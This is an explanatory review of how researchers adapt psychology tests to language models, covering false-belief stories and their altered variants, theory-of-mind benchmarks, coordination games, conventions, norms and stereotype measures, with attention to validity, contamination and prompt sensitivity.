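# Psychology experiments on language models: theory of mind, coordination, conventions and stereotypes

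## What these tests measure and how a psychology experiment becomes a model test

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because the models take in and produce ordinary language, researchers can give them tests that psychologists and economists wrote for people. Many of those tests measure how people infer what someone else believes, predict which option a partner will pick, come to share a custom as a group, or associate traits with men or women. Researchers want to know whether models can do what people do on these tests and, if so, whether they do it through anything like reasoning about others.

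Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, distinguish research that examines the model itself, as these experiments do, from two closely related kinds of research. One uses a model as an instrument for assessing people, and the other uses a model as a stand-in for human subjects. Li, Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the three, because each needs its own standard of evidence. For example, a model's success at imitating survey respondents may be weak evidence of how it handles another person's beliefs.

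### The same task for a person and for a model

In the best-known story test, Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. A child who has watched the scene is asked to point to where Maxi will look when he comes back. When the test is given to a model, the scene becomes a paragraph of text. It might break off at "Maxi comes back and looks for his chocolate in the", and the researcher checks whether the model continues with "cupboard" or "drawer".

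A matching game is shorter still. For *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling asked acquaintances to name heads or tails, with a prize for both partners if they named the same one. Schelling (1980) reports that 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two people drawn at random from this sample would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they each flipped a coin. A model receives the same instructions as text, usually with a request to reply in one word. Its partner may be a person, another model or a second run of the same model. The prize is normally just points mentioned in the text.

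Banaji (2002) describes a word-pairing task in which a person rapidly pairs words like "scholar" and "athlete" with the faces of African Americans while the experimenter measures how long each pairing takes. Fast pairings indicate a strong association. A model's response time depends on its hardware and the length of its answer, so researchers need a different measure. In one common version, they give the model two names or group labels and a list of words, have it write one of the two beside each word, and count how often its choices follow the stereotype. This version measures choice instead of speed, and the two may not reflect the same thing.

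### The parts of a model test

The researcher supplies a text called the prompt, which contains the story or the rules of the game, the question, and usually an instruction about the form of the answer. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

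Picking at random according to these probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$, then at temperature $T$ the program uses

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives "heads" a probability of 80% and "tails" 20%. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 they become 94% and 6%, at 2 they become 67% and 33%, and close to zero the program almost always picks "heads". In the matching game, two separate runs of this model would match 68% of the time at temperature 1 and nearly always at temperature 0, even though neither run involves any reasoning about a partner.

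The choice of model also matters. A base model has had only the first stage of training, next-token prediction, and works best with text to complete, like the unfinished sentence about Maxi. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to follow requests, often using human ratings of its answers, as Keller and Eisenmann explain. Raters may well prefer even-handed answers about social groups, so the tuned model can answer a question about stereotypes quite differently from its base model.

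A researcher may let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Reasoning models do this by default because their developers trained them to work through problems at length. A one-word answer and an answer given after a page of reasoning are results from two different tests, even if the story is the same. The written reasoning is useful to read, but it is also model output and may leave out whatever actually produced the answer.

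A model in these experiments carries nothing over from one run to the next unless someone feeds earlier text back in. In a repeated game, the researcher's program therefore writes the history into each new prompt, including the model's earlier choices, its partner's choices and the model's points so far. This record is the model's only information about its partner, and the experimenter decides how many rounds it covers.

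To score the Maxi story, the researcher can look for the word "cupboard" in the answer or compare the probabilities of "cupboard" and "drawer". Open answers need a human or a second model as judge. In every case the researcher has to decide how to handle refusals and muddled replies, and has to know what score guessing would produce. Guessing between two places gets one story right half the time and two stories right a quarter of the time.

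### Where the terms come from

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and people can use them to predict what others will do. To test for it, they showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four videotapes of a person struggling to get at bananas. After each tape, she chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

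Premack and Woodruff did not think this settled the matter, and the rival explanations they listed are still useful. Sarah might have matched objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, which they ruled out by putting every object in every scene. She might have been completing a sequence familiar from her own attempts to reach things. Or she might have picked what she would do herself, which requires understanding the actor's goal but not inferring what the actor knows. They proposed testing this last explanation by changing the actor, since Sarah's choices should stay the same whoever is on the tape if she consults only her own preferences.

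When a language model takes Sarah's place, completing familiar sequences becomes the default explanation for its answers, because that is what the model was trained to do. Keller and Eisenmann caution that a simple training goal does not show that the model learned a simple procedure.

The Maxi story is a stricter test because Maxi has a false belief about where the chocolate is. If his belief were true, a child could answer correctly by reporting where the chocolate is, and the answer would reveal nothing about the child's view of Maxi's mind. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the design in 1983 with two such sketches, and PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry reproduces their abstract. None of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both sketches, while 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds did.

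Coordination games call for a prediction of another kind. In a coordination game, players do best by making matching choices, and more than one match would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates this with two people who want to have dinner together and do not mind where (each cell gives A's payoff, then B's):

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
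| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nothing in the table favours either restaurant. Schelling argued that people still coordinate by finding a focal point, an option that stands out and that each expects the other to notice. Each player has to guess "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do". The option should be unique as well as prominent. One of Schelling's maps had a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones.

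A favourite option can look like a focal point, so Schelling also ran a version in which the players' interests conflicted. If both said heads, player A got $3 and B got $2; if both said tails, the sums were reversed. Still, 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's said heads. Most B's gave up the larger prize because they expected A to say heads, which is better evidence that players think about their partners than matching answers in the plain game are.

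A group has a convention once it solves a coordination problem the same way again and again. David Lewis gave the standard analysis in *Convention* (1969), and the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out its conditions. In a recurring situation, everyone conforms to some regularity and expects everyone else to. Everyone has roughly the same preferences, and wants everyone to conform as long as nearly all the others do. There must also be an alternative regularity that everyone would want followed if nearly all the others followed it, such as driving on the left instead of the right. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

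No record of behaviour can establish all of that. In the naming game, randomly paired players repeatedly try to pick the same name. If a group of models settles on one name, the log shows conformity, and reruns that end on other names show that the choice was arbitrary, but neither establishes common knowledge. Some philosophers don't think a convention requires it. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked that condition, and Tyler Burge argued that a people who thought their language the only possible one would still be following a convention in speaking it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) drops the requirement of a group as well, arguing that one individual can have conventions that coordinate past and future selves. Research on models mostly needs only a weaker sense of "convention", a shared and arbitrary way of doing something that each member follows because the others do.

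Following a social norm, unlike following a convention, may require people to give something up. Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, ties social norms to situations where interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies and prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish or reward them. A norm can exist under this definition even if nobody is seen following it. The Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay, so a study that counted only returned favours would miss their norm of repaying help.

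Nobody knows whether models have expectations in Bicchieri's sense, so Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, define norms by behaviour and leave the mechanism for later. They count a regularity as a norm if members maintain it through their reactions to those who follow or break it, and if a similar group in the same setting could have ended up with a different one. By this definition, animals that all drink at the only water source have no norm of drinking there. An experimenter can test both conditions by removing the players' means of rewarding and punishing one another to see whether the regularity disappears, and by rerunning the experiment to see whether the same regularity always emerges.

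Banaji defines stereotypes as beliefs, knowledge and expectations about social groups. They need not be false. For example, many neurosurgeons are men, but someone applies the stereotype when they conclude that a particular woman cannot be one. Banaji credits the journalist Walter Lippmann with introducing the concept to the social sciences in 1922, though *Was Walter Lippmann Interested in Stereotyping?* (2009) disputes this. The term covers associations as well as stated beliefs, and the pairing task is designed to measure associations.

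### Three meanings of "latent social reasoning"

"Latent" social reasoning is processing about other people or agents, which researchers infer because they cannot see it directly. The phrase is used for three separate claims.

Sometimes "theory of mind" means an ability that shows in behaviour. To support a claim that a model has it, a researcher needs correct answers on many newly written stories and on control stories in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate. A model that always names the first location passes the original story but fails the control. Even then the ability may be narrow. Li and colleagues cite a distinction between "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what someone will do, and "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting to a partner during an interaction. Story questions can show only the literal kind.

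Sometimes it means an internal representation, in which the numbers the model computes as it reads encode where Maxi thinks the chocolate is separately from where it really is. Researchers cannot establish this from answers alone. They have to find a pattern of internal activity that tracks the belief across stories, then alter that pattern and check that the answer changes to match. The alteration matters because a model can contain information that plays no role in what it writes.

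Sometimes it means an association or tendency that surfaces only under indirect testing. This sense comes from research on people. In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Banaji (1995) define implicit cognition as the influence of past experience that a person cannot identify by introspection. Studying it requires indirect measures, which do not reveal what the experimenter is assessing. The evidence in a model would be even-handed answers to direct questions but skewed pairings on an indirect task, across many wordings. The human theory only partly applies to models, because it assumes a person who can introspect on some things but not others. In a model, the difference may only mean that tuning changed its answers to direct questions but not its word associations. Such an association may also involve no reasoning about anyone.

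### Whether a test measures what it is named after

Psychologists call this property construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recounts that the idea grew up around traits, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly, and divides it into more specific kinds. Roughly, a false-belief test has face validity if it looks like a test of understanding beliefs, and content validity if it covers the important parts of theory of mind. A test with one type of story covers little, since Premack and Woodruff's list of mental states also includes guessing, doubting and pretending. The test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other theory-of-mind tests, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with scores on tests of something else, such as reading comprehension. It has predictive validity if its scores predict how the test-taker deals with an actual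 partner.

*AI Psychometrics* (2026) applies several of these standards to models and adds external validity, meaning that the psychological patterns in a model's answers match those in people's answers. Such a match is informative but easy to read too much into, because a model trained on human writing could reproduce human response patterns without the processes that produce them in people.

A test can also be valid for one kind of test-taker but not for another. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the standard false-belief task is hard even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false, because the child must follow two characters, realise that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations. The main worry with children is therefore that they will fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure, whereas the worry with models is more often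 that they will pass without it. Two threats of this second kind come up repeatedly.

One is contamination, which means that the test, or publications about it, appeared in the model's training data. The Maxi story and similar stories fill textbooks, articles and lecture notes, most of which also give the right answer and explain it. A model trained on this material can answer "cupboard" much like a student who saw the exam beforehand. Changing the names and the chocolate removes the exact wording but not the plot, which the model may also have learned. Famous games have the same problem. A model may have learned from its training text that people tend to say "heads", and how Schelling interpreted this.

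The other is prompt sensitivity, where a model's answers change with wording, order, labels or language that should not matter. If Maxi's chocolate is in a drawer, it should make no difference whether the question mentions the drawer or the cupboard first. If the score changes anyway, it partly measures the phrasing, and a researcher who tried only one phrasing cannot tell how much. Li and colleagues list this among the main unresolved problems. What should not matter depends on the task, though. Order is irrelevant to a story question, but players in a matching game may use it to coordinate. Schelling once asked people to vote with the majority after a first ballot in which two candidates, Jones and Robinson, had tied. Sixteen of 18 chose Jones, apparently because Jones came earlier on the list.

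## Story questions about what other people believe

Most of the evidence on theory of mind in language models comes from short stories with a question at the end. The stories differ in what the reader has to work out, and a model can be nearly perfect on one kind and poor on another.

### Five kinds of story

Maxi's chocolate is an *unexpected transfer* story, in which an object moves while someone is away. In an *unexpected contents* story, a container has a misleading label. Keller and Eisenmann describe a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Someone finds the closed bag and reads the label, and the reader has to say what that person believes is inside.

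*Faux pas* stories involve feelings as well as beliefs. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, reprint one in which Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The reader has to understand that the remark hurts Jill and that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new.

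*Strange stories* are about people who say things they don't literally mean, such as white lies, sarcasm and bluffs. For example, a boy unwraps a jumper he hates and tells his aunt it is just what he wanted. The reader has to explain why he said that.

*Higher-order* stories involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. Suppose Anna moves Ben's keys from the hall to the kitchen, unaware that Ben is watching through the window. Ben will look in the kitchen, but Anna thinks that Ben believes the keys are in the hall. Ben's belief about the keys is first-order, and Anna's belief about Ben's belief is second-order. Each further person in the chain ("Carl suspects that Anna thinks that Ben believes...") adds an order.

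### The first results

The early studies tested models that developers have long since replaced. Their scores are history, but their designs are still worth knowing.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2024) gave eleven models 40 newly written false-belief tasks, half of them unexpected contents and half unexpected transfer. Each task had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three close variants in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed version of all four. For example, if the original bag holds popcorn and is labeled "chocolate", the reversed one holds chocolate and is labeled "popcorn". A model got credit for a task only if it solved all eight scenarios. This rule defeats some simple strategies, such as always repeating the label, which fails when the character has already learned what is in the bag.

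The oldest models solved none of the tasks. Two OpenAI models from November 2022 and March 2023 solved 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-old children. According to *LLMs Can Get Inside Your Head*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, GPT-4 solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks but only 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks.

These percentages are lower than the share of individual scenarios a model gets right. If a model gets each scenario right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it solves a fraction $p^8$ of the tasks. A score of 75% then corresponds to getting about 96% of scenarios right, and a score of 20% to about 82%. This conversion is rough because real errors probably cluster. A model that guessed between two answers would solve about one task in 256.

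So GPT-4 wasn't guessing, but it might still have been doing something simpler than reasoning about beliefs. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call on researchers to rule out such alternatives one by one, as those who study animals and children do. One alternative is associative learning, in which GPT-4 would have learned to link a character's having been away with looking in the old place.

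A language model can be used to test how far such associations go. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes an experiment in which Trott and colleagues compared people's answers to a false-belief story with the probabilities GPT-3 gave to its possible endings. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, and its probabilities did not fully account for people's sensitivity to what the character knew. Word patterns can therefore partly explain a text reader's success on such stories, but the GPT-3 results don't show how much better a larger model could do with them.

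Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B a wider set of tests: false-belief stories, faux pas stories, strange stories, an irony test and a hinting test, in which someone might say "It's a bit hot in here" to get a window opened. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. The researchers also wrote new items for every test that was already public.

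People and all three models were close to perfect on false belief, including on the new items. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but well below them on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, scored above people on faux pas.

The scored question was whether the speaker knew the relevant fact (did Lisa know that the curtains were new?), and the expected answer was always no. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 mostly replied that the story doesn't specify this, which is literally true. Only two of 349 responses said the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right. Evidently GPT-4 could work out the likelier explanation but would not commit to it when asked a yes-or-no question.

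LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem, as its high score on the original test may have come from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know. The researchers wrote versions of six new stories in which the speaker probably did know, and neutral versions that suggested nothing either way. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly, but LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the two kinds of story.

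The main early study of higher-order beliefs is *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024). It compared five models with a new sample of adults, using newly written stories and true-or-false statements about beliefs up to the sixth order. GPT-4 reached the adult level overall and beat adults at the sixth order, and Google's Flan-PaLM came close to the adult level overall. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 and two other model families beat children aged 7 to 10 on first-order false beliefs, but that accuracy fell on second-order ones.

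Beating adults at the sixth order is less impressive than it sounds, because a person has to hold five or six nested clauses in mind while checking them against a remembered story, whereas a model has the whole story and the statement in its input when it answers. Street and colleagues included factual statements of similar length, which help to identify readers who have lost track of the story, but this control doesn't remove the difference in memory between people and models.

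### Why broad batteries give lower scores

*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined eight kinds of story task in one multiple-choice test. GPT-4 scored 75.3% overall, compared with 86.1% for people, but it did better than people on the false-belief stories. The same model can therefore score near-perfectly on the classic items and only moderately on a broader test.

One reason is that the classic items were hard for people in a way that does not apply to models. As Strachan and colleagues note, a person has to set aside what they themselves know about where the object is. A model has no view of its own to suppress, at least none that comes from being in the room. The plot is also very familiar from training text, and the answer is usually a single word that appears in the story. (Models of that period often failed when researchers altered the familiar plot slightly.)

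ToMBench has since become easy too. *ZenGen* (ZenGen Team, 2026) took the best score by any model in its pool on each dimension of ToMBench and reports a median of 90.6% for these scores. The best model could differ between dimensions, so no single model necessarily scored that high overall.

The team designed its own test, SoMBench, to be harder. It has 284 scenarios and 3,481 questions covering 71 kinds of task, from recognising nested beliefs to negotiating and judging when someone has broken a norm. Of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 72.1%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (69.4%) and GPT-5.5 (69.1%). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.5%, and the small open model Qwen3-8B came last with 42.7%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since the test came out in July 2026.

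It would be easy to conclude that the best of these models misunderstands more than a quarter of social situations. The scores by question format suggest otherwise:

| Format | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the one correct answer | 713 | 94.5% |
| Choose all correct answers | 626 | 55.6% |
| Judge whether a claim is supported | 1,661 | 64.1% |
| Write an open answer | 481 | 62.9% |

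Each scenario comes with questions in all four formats, so the situations are largely the same in every row. The questions differ, but scoring must explain part of the gap. A model gets credit for a "choose all" question only if it selects every correct option and no incorrect ones. If there are four options and errors are independent, a model that judges each option correctly 86% of the time would get the full set right only about 55% of the time.

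Weighted by the number of questions, the four formats average about 69% overall, but the ZenGen Team gives averages of about 59% for both short and long stories. Both sets of averages should cover the same models and questions, so at least one must be wrong or calculated differently. The large advantage of single-choice questions is probably real, but the 94.5% figure may be wrong.

The way the questions were chosen also lowers the scores. Just over half are rewritten variants, which the team chose partly because several models had got them wrong. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it will produce low scores whatever the models' average ability in ordinary situations.

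Story length seems to matter very little. The models averaged 58.9% on long stories and 58.7% on short ones. But SoMBench counts any story over 500 characters as long, which in English is about eighty or ninety words. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a model would follow a belief through a fifty-page transcript.

Ambiguity is harder to rule out. Fifteen students with a background in psychology checked the questions, solving each one before seeing the key. They accepted 3,034 of 3,484 as written. About one in eight needed fixing or dropping, and the team revised nearly all of these. The check was careful, but agreement between two reviewers doesn't guarantee that most people would choose the same answer. In ToMBench, people matched the key on 86.8% of false-belief questions but only 70% of persuasion questions. SoMBench's ranking includes no human score, so we can't tell whether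 72% is far below, about equal to or better than an ordinary adult's score.

Some of the difficulty probably comes from social inference. The models averaged 41% on detecting inconsistent beliefs and 46% on judging how certain a character is, well below their average on the whole test. The same four question formats recur across the tasks, so format alone is unlikely to explain why these two are so much harder. *CogToM* (Tong and colleagues, 2026) also found uneven abilities in 22 models, including the now superseded GPT-5.1, using more than 8,000 questions of 46 kinds.

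### Asking for all the beliefs in a story

A model can answer one question about a story correctly and still be wrong about the rest of it. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about where Bob thinks *Alice* believes the ball is. Bob didn't see the move, so he should assume that Alice also believes the ball is in the box.

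To catch such errors, Bawatneh and colleagues had models read 895 stories from ToMBench and list the facts of each story along with every character's relevant beliefs. They then compared each list with an answer key. If $P$ is the share of the model's statements that match the key and $R$ is the share of the key's statements that the model found, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If 12 of a model's 20 statements match 12 of the 24 in the key, then $P=0.6$ and $R=0.5$, and the model scores about 55%.

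Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at listing beliefs, with 61.6%, and scored 80.7% on the ordinary ToMBench questions about the same stories. The gap means little because the two scores are on different scales, but the models also ranked differently on the two tasks. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, came second at listing beliefs and last of nine at answering the questions. Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every question about a story correctly but said a character knew about an event that happened while the character was away.

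In a second task, ten models were given 22,343 belief statements to label. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 86% of labels correct. The models had most trouble labelling whether information was private, shared between some characters or known to everyone, and none got more than 75% of these labels right. Nesting made little difference, with 72% accuracy on first-order beliefs and 75% on higher-order ones.

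The absolute scores depend heavily on other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key, and GPT-5 decided which statements matched. When Bawatneh and colleagues checked Claude against human annotators on 21 stories, it scored only 73% on the listing task. Replacing GPT-5 as judge with Llama 3.3 raised the other models' scores by 14 to 19 points, though their order barely changed. Gemini's score of 61.6% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it missed four beliefs in ten. The finding that models list facts more reliably than they list who believes them is more informative. The results include no human participants. Developers have since released successors to the leading models tested, which include GPT-5 and the two Gemini models.

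A correct answer to a fixed question shows that a model can get from that story to that answer. If the model also passes matched controls, it isn't relying on any of the simple rules that those controls exclude. The answer doesn't show how the model reached it, or whether the model would be right about another character in the same scene. Wrong answers can also be misread, since GPT-4's failures on the faux pas test occurred mostly because it refused to commit to a conclusion.

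### When the player has to use the belief

Story questions also don't show whether a model would act on what it infers. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) replaced the stories with two games. They use "mentalization" to mean inferring other people's beliefs and intentions and using them to guide one's own choices. They collected 2,099 runs from four model families and tested 251 people. The people thought they were playing against another person, but every opponent was a computer program.

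In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while the employer, a computer program, chooses whether to inspect. The program tracked the player's habits and accounted for what the player would expect it to do next. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 cents a round, which did not differ significantly from what people earned in points. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned between 14 and 19 cents. DeepSeek's model shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which is a poor strategy against an employer that learns the player's habits.

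Sohail and colleagues then had these three models predict the employer's move before making their own. All three improved, and GPT-4.1's earnings rose from 18.5 to 27.8 cents, about the human level. GPT-4.1 may have benefited from thinking about its opponent, since its predictions were better than chance. But Gemini's earnings rose from 14.2 to 22.4 cents even though its predictions were worse than chance. A simpler explanation for at least part of the improvement is that the extra step stopped the models from repeating the same choice. The groups that switched more often earned more.

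The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z when models played. Each opponent program reasoned at one of three levels, from level 0, which doesn't model the player's reasoning, to level 2, which models the player as reasoning about the program. People did slightly worse against higher-level opponents, and DeepSeek's model did much worse. GPT-5 did better against higher-level opponents, and it outperformed people at every level.

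Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the choices. In both games, the model that best fitted GPT-5's choices included reasoning about the opponent's reasoning. This is stronger evidence than a total score, but it still only describes behaviour. In the inspection game, the fitted model predicted that GPT-5 would change its choice in 43% of rounds, but it did so in 53%. A player can also exploit a pattern in a program's moves without attributing beliefs to the program.

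The comparison with people was also uneven. GPT-5 had no time limit, could reason before each move and had the last ten rounds written out in its prompt. People had three seconds per move in rock-paper-scissors and had to remember the earlier rounds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record, or restricting the models in the same way, would strengthen their claims. They collected the model data between August and October 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four they tested.

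## What happens when the stories are altered or newly written

A small change to a false-belief story can reverse the right answer while leaving most of the words in place. A model that has only learned how such stories usually end will still give the old answer. Since early 2023, researchers have used such changes to find out why models score highly on false-belief tests.

### The transparent bag

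*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) starts from Kosinski's story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. Given the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" to complete, GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate", the correct answer.

Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic and added that you can see what is inside, but kept the label the same. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she should believe the bag holds popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

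When the same story continued with "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", the result was different, and GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, but traced it to an accidental extra space before "Sam finds the bag", which made the model switch to "chocolate".

Ullman made seven other alterations, four of them to a transfer story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer when completing a sentence about what the character believes or thinks.

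| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, not *in* them | basket | 97% |
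| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% |

Some of these altered stories are more ambiguous than others. The phone-call story still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader could take as a hint that the call didn't settle the matter. But the answer "chocolate" is hard to defend in the story where Sam filled the bag herself.

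GPT-3.5 is long out of date. In *A T-o-M test*, an informal trial on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus completed the transparent-bag story with "popcorn", while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 still answered "chocolate". Developers have since replaced those models too. Ullman's stories have been on the web for almost four years, so a current model that gets them right may have been trained on them. New stories and tasks are better tests of recent models.

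### Better on the originals, worse on the alterations

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) applied Ullman's alterations systematically to Kosinski's 40 stories. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. On the transfer stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the original belief questions correctly. Its accuracy was 83% when someone had told the character about the move, 69% when the question was about the person who moved the object, and 0% when the containers were transparent or the object was on them rather than inside.

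An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, had scored 67% with transparent containers and 71% with objects on top. So as the models got better at the classic story, they got worse at some of its variants. The samples are small, with 73 transfer items spread over five categories, but a drop to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

This is the best evidence that the models were matching a pattern. A model that has learned more firmly that the character looks in the old place will do better on the original stories but fail whenever the character knows the object is no longer there. Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but cannot do 213 × 261, it probably memorised the small ones, and reporting its score as 99% would be misleading.

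Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might tend to give the usual ending. People seldom write down what is obvious, and a story in which John sees the cat and walks over to it is dull, so a model trained on written text may predict that the character will make a mistake. Training models to be helpful may also lead them to treat every detail as important, including a label that Sam cannot read. The second explanation is less damning, because human readers also assume that a writer mentions things for a reason.

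### Whether the mistake is about belief

People also fail some of the altered stories. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that Strachan and colleagues' human participants did worse on them too, though the models did significantly worse still. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, consider it unsettled whether this fragility separates models from people. The human errors do at least undermine Shapira and colleagues' proposed rule that a model lacks theory of mind in general if it fails a single test, because many adults would also fail by that rule.

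The other reply is that a model may go wrong at some step before it gets to the belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for that step by spelling out one inference at a time. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a label that reads "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves ice cream or jam. They sampled 20 answers from GPT-4 for each of 14 such stories:

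| Wording of the story | Correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| ...and anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| ...and recognizes what it says | 27% |
| ...and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| ...and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Guessing would give 50%, so with the original wording something was drawing GPT-4 to the label. The fourth and fifth wordings are controls, which show that an extra sentence, or any mention of Anna's mind, explains only part of the improvement. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the most helpful wording it was tested on.

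Keller and Eisenmann take these results to mean that the models lacked knowledge of the physical world, since a system that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. The second row of the table does not fit this explanation well, because telling GPT-4 that anyone can see inside made no difference. Telling it that Anna recognized what she was looking at did help, but knowing that people usually recognize what they see is arguably part of understanding minds, as Pi and colleagues concede.

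The successful wording also nearly gives away the answer, because once Anna recognizes the ice cream, the model only has to connect her delight to it. Still, a model that simply repeated the label in every story of this type would have repeated it here too. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than what people do, and their results support both claims.

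### Stories selected because a model fails them

Any fixed set of stories can end up in training data, so *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a program that writes new stories designed to make a particular model fail. It builds the stories from a list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an apple, salting it or telling someone about it in private. After each action, it updates its record of what is true and what each character believes. It can also add a secret observer, or a witness who misses the event because they are distracted by a phone. The program works out the correct answers from its own records, so no language model writes the answer key. When people checked 100 questions, 99% of their answers agreed with the key.

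To find a hard story, the program adds three actions at a time. After each addition it questions the model about the unfinished story $s$ and computes the share of correct answers, $g(s)$. It then tries out random continuations to estimate how likely the story is to end up meeting the researchers' requirements, such as a certain number of characters. From this it computes a penalty $h(s)$, which is at most 0.1 and is lower for more promising stories. It continues with the unfinished stories that have the lowest total

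$$f(s)=g(s)+h(s)$$

It drops stories the model gets right and extends those the model gets wrong. It can test 50 unfinished stories for each one it produces.

Selection of this kind lowers even a good model's score. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its errors are independent, and each story has five questions. With 50 stories, there is a 95% chance that the model will answer two or fewer questions correctly on at least one story. A researcher who kept only the worst story would then report a score of 40% or less.

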